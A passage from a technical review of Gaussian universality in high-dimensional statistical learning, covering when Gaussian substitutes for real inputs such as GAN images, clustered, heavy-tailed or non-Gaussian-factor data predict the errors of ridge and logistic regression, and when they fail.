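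and a linear student does no better than chance on clusters of equal size. In one of their experiments, a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons and a quadratic activation trained on 200,000 synthetic examples in 100 dimensions. It reached a test accuracy of 91.1%, and its outputs were distributed much like those of the best classifier. For networks trained on real images, Cohen and colleagues found that the classification threshold depends on the directions in which each class varies (the eigenvectors of its covariance) rather than on the amounts of variance.

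### Generated images as Gaussian mixtures

There is a mathematical reason to expect Gaussian mixtures to work for generated images. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as…*, start from a property of Gaussian vectors called concentration. If a function of the vector never changes by more than the vector does, its random fluctuations do not grow with the number of dimensions.

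A GAN turns a Gaussian vector into an image through a series of layers, each of which can stretch distances only by a limited factor. For ReLU and max-pooling the factor is at most one, and for a linear layer it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. If the total stretching does not grow with the dimension, the images inherit the concentration property, and so do the features that another network computes from them. Limiting the singular values of the weights, a common way of stabilising GAN training, helps to ensure this.

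The theorem concerns the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of examples. It assumes that there are a fixed number of classes, each with concentrated feature vectors, and that the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Under these assumptions, the matrix's eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors behave as if each class were Gaussian with that class's actual mean and covariance. The theorem therefore covers methods that depend on the data through such quantities, including spectral clustering and classifiers trained with the square loss. It does not alone cover logistic regression, for which the evidence is the close fit on GAN pictures described above.

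Seddik and colleagues checked the result on 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers generated by BigGAN, a large image generator. They computed features with three standard image-recognition networks and compared the Gram matrices with those of Gaussian mixtures that had the same means and covariances. The eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors matched closely. They also matched for real ImageNet photographs of the same three classes, although the proof does not cover real photographs because nobody has expressed them as a smooth function of Gaussian numbers. For the photographs, they compared only the Gram matrices, not the test errors of trained classifiers.

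## When Gaussian substitutes give the wrong error

The formulas predicted the error of ridge regression on real images but not the error of logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs. In both calculations, the inputs were replaced with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance. Gaussian universality is the property that this replacement leaves the errors unchanged. Theorists have proved it for several kinds of data and have also solved models in which it fails.

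### The central-limit argument

The central limit theorem makes a student's weighted sum ŵ·x/√d on a fresh input nearly Gaussian if no term dominates and the terms are only weakly dependent. The mean and covariance of the inputs then determine the sum's distribution. This argument fails if the trained weights line up with a direction in which the inputs are far from Gaussian.

*Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) gives two examples that violate this condition. In one, the inputs have independent ±1 coordinates, and the loss is zero when the student's weighted sum of the inputs is +1 or −1 and positive otherwise. A student with weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the others has zero training loss for any number of examples. On Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, no weight vector of the same norm comes close to zero training loss once n/d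 is large enough.

In the other example, the student's weights all have equal size, but the input coordinates depend strongly on one another because each input has only one non-zero coordinate, of size ±√d. Every weighted sum is then +1 or −1, so the average absolute value is 1, compared with √(2/π), about 0.80, for a Gaussian sum with the same variance.

Saeed and Montanari call a set of weight vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the weighted sums of the inputs become Gaussian for all vectors in the set at once. For inputs with independent coordinates, one such set contains the vectors of bounded length whose largest entry goes to zero. They prove that if the student's weights must lie in a domain of Gaussianity, the lowest training loss has the same limit for the actual inputs and for the Gaussian ones, even if the loss is not convex. Extending this result to the test error requires further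 conditions.

The central limit theorem alone does not prove this, because the trained weights depend on the training examples. The proof instead mixes the actual input matrix X with a Gaussian matrix G as sin(t)·X + cos(t)·G and shows that the lowest training loss barely changes as t goes from 0 to π/2.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, had earlier proved universality for a random-features student with a convex loss. They replaced the training examples one at a time with Gaussian ones. A strongly convex penalty ensures that each replacement changes the trained weights only a little. To get from the training loss to the test error, they added small multiples of the overlaps q and m to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to each multiplier, at zero, is the corresponding overlap. If the minima agree for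 all small multipliers, the overlaps and test errors therefore agree too. The proof assumes a smooth, odd activation, but in simulations with d = 200 and n = 600 the equivalence also held for ReLU.

For data with several classes, the natural substitute has one Gaussian per class. In *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, Dandi, Stephan and colleagues (2023) proved that this substitute gives the right training error if the student's sums are close to Gaussian within each class, for all allowed weight vectors. Under additional conditions, it also gives the right test error. They verified the near-Gaussian condition for random features of Gaussian clusters. To test the substitute on realistic data, they generated clothing images with a GAN trained on Fashion-MNIST, computed 1,176 random features of each image and separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes.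 A mixture of ten Gaussians gave nearly the same errors as the images, for both ridge and logistic regression.

### Clustered inputs with a teacher's labels

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, studied inputs that are drawn from clusters but labelled by a teacher rather than by cluster. Using the replica method, they found conditions under which the clusters make no difference, so a single Gaussian can replace the whole mixture.

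The main condition is that the teacher's weight vector is uncorrelated with every cluster centre, both before and after the clusters' covariance matrices have acted on the centres. A teacher with random weights satisfies this. When this condition holds, the positions of the centres do not affect the errors if the penalty is ℓ2 and reversing the signs of both the label and the sum changes neither the loss nor the teacher's rule. If all clusters also have the same covariance, the errors equal those for a single Gaussian with that covariance.

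When λ goes to zero and the training loss has a unique minimum, even the shape of the shared covariance no longer matters. A linear change of coordinates makes the inputs round, and without a penalty the student's predictions do not depend on the coordinates. The largest α at which a flat boundary can separate the training set is therefore also the same as for a single round Gaussian.

A teacher aligned with the centres changes the error. Pesce and colleagues solved the case of ridge regression on two round clusters with centres ±v, where the teacher is linear and its labels have noise of variance Δ. Let π = w*·v/√d be the overlap of the teacher with the centre. The squared error on a fresh noisy label is then the error for a single round Gaussian multiplied by 1 − π²A, with

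A = (1 − a)²(‖v‖²a² + 2a − 1) / [(Δ + (1 − a)²ρ)(1 + ‖v‖²a)²].

Here a is the same shrinkage factor as in ridge regression on two labelled clusters. The training error changes by the same factor.

For α = 2, λ = 1, ρ = 1, ‖v‖ = 1 and Δ = 0.25, a is about 0.586 and A is about 0.083. A teacher that points exactly at the centre (π = 1) lowers the error by 8%, but an overlap of 0.1 lowers it by less than 0.1% because π enters squared. When λ is above about 2.2, A is negative and alignment increases the error. As λ goes to zero, the correction disappears for α > 1, because a tends to 1, but remains for α < 1.

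A Gaussian matched to the covariance of all the inputs gives the right error here, even with an aligned teacher. Along the line through the centres, the inputs as a whole have variance 1 + ‖v‖² instead of 1. With this larger variance, the eigenvalue formula for ridge regression yields exactly the factor 1 − π²A. Pesce and colleagues describe this factor as a breakdown of Gaussian universality, but they compare against a Gaussian with the covariance of one cluster.

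A Gaussian substitute with the same overall covariance can give the wrong error for classification with the logistic loss. Suppose the teacher labels inputs by the sign of their weighted sum, and its weight vector points towards the cluster centre v, with ‖v‖ = 3. Only 0.6% of the inputs then lie within 0.5 of the teacher's boundary, because the boundary runs through the gap between the clusters. For a Gaussian with the same variance along this direction, 13% do, so the substitute contains far more examples that are hard to classify.

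### Random teachers on real images

Pesce and colleagues tested the conditions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They computed random features of the images, discarded the real labels and used a random teacher to label the features, with noise of variance 0.3 or 3. As the penalty λ went to zero, the training and test errors of both ridge and logistic regression followed the curves for a single round Gaussian. The interpolation peak and the separability threshold appeared where the theory predicted. At λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, the shape of the input distribution matters, and a Gaussian with the covariance of the features gave good predictions in the two cases they plotted, ridge regression on CIFAR-10 and logistic regression on MNIST.

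Pesce and colleagues trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 without random features, using raw pixels, a wavelet scattering transform or orthogonal projections instead, and fitted by ridge regression with a vanishing penalty. The training error still matched the Gaussian prediction perfectly, but the test error now clearly deviated from it.

The agreement in training error is weak evidence about the images, because linear algebra guarantees it. Least squares can fit any part of the vector of n training labels that lies in the d-dimensional space spanned by the columns of the input matrix. A linear teacher's signal lies entirely in that space, but the noise does not, and a share (n − d)/n of its squared length remains after the fit. The training error is therefore Δ(1 − 1/α) for any input matrix with linearly independent columns, Gaussian or not.

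This guarantee does not extend to the test error. Suppose half of the inputs have a variance of 0.1 in every coordinate and the other half a variance of 1.9. The overall covariance is the identity, as for a standard Gaussian. At α = 2 the training error is Δ/2 for both these inputs and Gaussian ones, but the excess test error is about 2.3Δ for the two groups and Δ for the Gaussian. The examples with small variance contain little information about the teacher, so the student effectively has fewer examples. Pesce and colleagues suspect that differences in covariance between groups of images caused the deviations on CIFAR-10, and that random features even out these differences.

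These experiments test only the inputs, because a random teacher's labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, whereas a dataset's real labels usually correspond to its clusters. As the label noise grows without bound, the labels of a sign teacher become coin flips, and the result agrees with an earlier theorem by Gerace and colleagues on the training loss for random labels.

### Performance, score and minimiser

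Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers use the word "universality" for three different properties:

- Performance universality: the test error stays the same when Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replace the actual ones.
- Score universality: the student's weighted sum on a fresh input, its score, is Gaussian.
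- Minimiser universality: the trained weights, which vary from one training set to another, are approximately Gaussian.

Gaussian inputs can give the right test error even when the scores are not Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues showed this by training students on 50 examples in 30 dimensions. The input coordinates were independent, each with a two-peaked distribution, and a noisy linear teacher produced the labels. The loss was (1 − s)(z − y)² + s|z − y|, which changes from the squared loss to the absolute loss as s goes from 0 to 1. Gaussian inputs gave the right test error at s = 0, even though the scores were visibly non-Gaussian, but not for s > 0.

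To explain this, Yaakoubi and colleagues split the trained weights into their average over training sets, w̄, and a fluctuation around it. On a fresh input the score is approximately

w̄·x/√d + τg,

where g is an independent standard Gaussian number and τ measures the size of the fluctuations. The fluctuations are spread over many directions, so they contribute a Gaussian term whatever the inputs look like. The average w̄ contains what the student learns from almost every training set, and it can point in a direction where the inputs are not Gaussian. The score is Gaussian exactly when w̄·x is.

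For the squared loss, the equations for w̄ and τ involve only means and covariances, and so does the expected squared error. For any other loss, the trained weights also depend on the shape of the distribution of w̄·x.

This theory extends the proof technique of Gaussian comparison to inputs that need not be Gaussian, but Yaakoubi and colleagues state the required comparison principle without proving it. The formula for the score also assumes minimiser universality, for which they give a heuristic argument and know of no counterexample. The predictions agreed with their simulations. On a two-class MNIST task, the formula fitted the histograms of scores where a Gaussian with the same mean and variance did not, and predictions based on Gaussian scores did not match the measured test performance.

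The theory also assumes that the inputs are concentrated, which implies that ‖x‖²/d is nearly the same for every example. The mixture of variances 0.1 and 1.9 violates this assumption, so its effect on least squares does not contradict the result for the squared loss.

### Classes with non-Gaussian factors

The student's average weights point in a non-Gaussian direction most naturally when that direction separates the classes. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) analyses this case without relying on a conjecture. The inputs are sums of d fixed vectors, each multiplied by a random factor. A fixed number of these factors are informative about the label y = ±1. Informative factor k equals y·s_k + e_k, where s_k is a positive constant and e_k is noise of variance one. The other factors are pure noise. If all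 the noise is Gaussian, this is the usual mixture of two Gaussian clusters.

Mai and Liao proved that a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances gives the right training and test errors if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The distribution of the other factors doesn't matter, even though they account for almost all of the input's coordinates. There are enough uninformative factors for their effects to average out by the central limit theorem, but too few informative ones for the same to happen.

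For example, suppose one informative factor has s = √2 and its noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The factor is then 2.41 or 0.41 in one class and −2.41 or −0.41 in the other, so its sign always identifies the class. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the lowest possible error is 7.9%.

In this model, a classifier trained with the squared loss has the same distribution as one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture, so it cannot adapt to the actual shape of the informative factors. Its test error still differs from the Gaussian prediction because the test points are not Gaussian. Other losses do adapt. In experiments with 800 examples in 200 dimensions, logistic regression with the best penalty did better than the squared loss when one informative factor had ±1 noise. It did not do better on the matching Gaussian mixture, which agrees with Mai and Liao's earlier result that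 the squared loss is optimal there. Mai and Liao leave open which loss is best for non-Gaussian factors and whether the answer depends on n/d.

One Gaussian per class can therefore fail on real images if the features that distinguish the classes are far from Gaussian within a class. The close fits for even and odd digits suggest that this effect was small in that task, but it may not be small in others.

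### Heavy-tailed clusters

The central limit theorem also fails if the same random factor multiplies all coordinates of an input. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) studies two such clusters, with inputs x = yv + √S·z, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and the variance S is drawn anew for each example. The student's sum then contains √S times a Gaussian number. Adding more coordinates does not average out S, because all coordinates share it.

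Adomaityte and colleagues chose a family of distributions for S that gives the clusters power-law tails, with a parameter that sets how heavy the tails are. They kept the average of S at one, so every member of the family has the same covariance as a standard Gaussian cluster. With a weak penalty, the test error was lower than for Gaussian clusters under both squared and logistic loss. A few inputs lie very far out and account for much of the variance, so most of the others lie closer to their centre than in a Gaussian cluster.

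When the student is given the cluster centres and ‖v‖ = 1, the error is 15.9% for Gaussian clusters and 11.5% for inputs with finite variance but infinite fourth moments (the case a = 2 in their family). The logistic student can also separate the training set up to a larger α when the tails are heavier.

Heavy tails also change the best penalty λ, which is infinite for two equal round Gaussian clusters. Adomaityte and colleagues found that for heavy tails with a = 2, the best λ for the squared loss is finite and depends on α. As the tails become lighter, the best λ grows without limit, which recovers the Gaussian result. A finite λ is probably better for heavy tails because plain averaging gives noisy examples too much weight, as it does for clusters of different widths.

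They also tested data in which some inputs were Gaussian and the rest had infinite variance. No Gaussian can match the covariance of such data, yet the replica formulas still predicted the errors measured in 1,000 dimensions. The purely Gaussian clusters had the lowest test error here, so heavy tails do not always make a task easier.

If the labels are coin flips, the training loss (y − z)²/2 of unpenalised least squares is universal even for infinite variance. It equals (1 − 1/α)/2 for every α > 1. The linear-algebra argument applies again, with the random labels in place of the noise. The training error, meaning the share of predictions with the wrong sign, is not universal.

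### When samples and features grow as d²

The inputs in the cases so far were not Gaussian. A substitute can also fail for Gaussian inputs if the student learns a nonlinear function of them. Wen and colleagues traced the substitute's failure for random features, when n and p are of order d², to this nonlinearity.

When the number of samples n and the number of features p grow like d, a random-features student learns only the linear part of its target. If the target depends on one direction u, that part is a multiple of u·x, which is Gaussian. When n and p grow like d², the student also learns the quadratic part, which is proportional to (u·x)² − 1. This part has a strongly skewed distribution that a Gaussian substitute for the features cannot reproduce. If the quadratic part is instead a sum of about d²/2 products xᵢxⱼ with small random coefficients, it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit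 theorem.

Wen and colleagues compared these two kinds of target in simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 examples. Because the relevant covariances match, the Gaussian substitute predicts the same errors for both targets. They trained with either the squared or the hinge loss and measured either the squared error or the share of wrong labels. For the target with random coefficients, the predictions were right in all four combinations. For the target with a single direction, they were right only when the researchers trained with the squared loss and measured the squared error.

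Their proposed repair, the conditional Gaussian equivalent model, treats the important direction separately. For a target that depends on u·x, each feature becomes

κ1(fⱼ·u/√d)·(u·x) + ½κ2(fⱼ·u/√d)²·((u·x)² − 1) + a Gaussian remainder,

where fⱼ is the feature's weight vector and κ1 and κ2 are the averages of the activation's first and second derivatives. The remainder is independent of u·x and has the covariance of what is left of the features. The number u·x itself stays in the model, so the label still depends on it exactly. Wen and colleagues proved that this model gives the right training and test errors for a large class of losses and targets, and the method of Gaussian comparison still works on it. It also gives the right shape of the decision boundary. A classifier that has learned the quadratic part separates the classes with two parallel hyperplanes, which the ordinary Gaussian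 substitute misses.

### Higher-order statistics come later

Networks with trained hidden layers can also use non-Gaussian structure, but seem to do so only after learning the mean and covariance. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to distinguish standard Gaussian vectors from non-Gaussian ones, using fresh examples at every step. Each of a non-Gaussian vector's 128 coordinates was a cubic polynomial of its own Gaussian number. They could adjust the skewness and other higher-order statistics by changing the polynomial's coefficients.

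During training, they then tested the network on the actual non-Gaussian vectors and on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. The network first learned to use the mean and covariance, which both datasets share. Later it also learned the higher-order statistics, which improved its predictions on the actual data. Üre and colleagues found the same order in a version of the experiment that used T-shirt images from a small generator trained on Fashion-MNIST. Earlier work on networks trained with stochastic gradient descent had also reported this order, under the name distributional simplicity bias.

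A matched Gaussian should therefore describe such a network better early in training than late. The timing of the change depends on the data and the learning rate, and the experiments do not provide a rule for predicting it.

A similar order appears in kernel regression as the number of samples grows. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that contain examples of a linear task and an unlabelled query. The tasks come from a fixed training pool drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With few training prompts, the kernel student learns the average task of the pool. With more, it approximates ridge regression on the examples in the prompt, which is the best method for Gaussian tasks and also works on new ones. With many more, it learns the pool's higher-order statistics and uses them to identify individual training tasks. Its error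 on new tasks then rises again, while its error on training tasks keeps falling.

The higher-order statistics are learned last because they enter through polynomials of high degree, which have small kernel eigenvalues. With five dimensions and 16 tasks, measured errors agreed with the theory up to 50,000 prompts, the most that Turnbull and Simon could test. They also trained transformers, which learn their own features. When they removed higher-order statistics from the training tasks but kept the number of tasks the same, the transformers started to memorise much later. Generalisation therefore depended more on how Gaussian the tasks were than on how many there were.

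### Where a matched Gaussian can stand in

Which Gaussian substitute to use depends on how the labels relate to the inputs, the loss, and the error one wants to predict. The table lists what the substitute has to match in the solved cases. In every row except the last, n is proportional to d.

| Task | Substitute that gives the right test error |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression on a linear teacher, measured by squared error, if all inputs have nearly the same length | One Gaussian with the covariance of all inputs |
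| Symmetric convex loss with an ℓ2 penalty, labels from a symmetric teacher that ignores the clusters, clusters of equal covariance | One Gaussian with the covariance of a cluster |
| Classes with Gaussian informative factors | One Gaussian per class |
| Classes with a few non-Gaussian informative factors | Those factors with their actual distribution, and Gaussian noise for the rest |
| Inputs whose variance differs between examples | A Gaussian with a random variance for each example |
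| Random features with n and p of order d², target with one direction | The actual value of u·x, and Gaussian features for the rest |

A single covariance-matched Gaussian is thus a reasonable substitute for regression measured by squared error, and for tasks whose labels depend little on the non-Gaussian structure of the inputs. Image classification usually fits neither case, because its labels correspond to the clusters. In the last three rows, the correct model keeps the few quantities to which the central limit theorem does not apply and replaces everything else with Gaussian noise. These quantities are known in advance in the solved models, but for a new dataset one would first have to find them.
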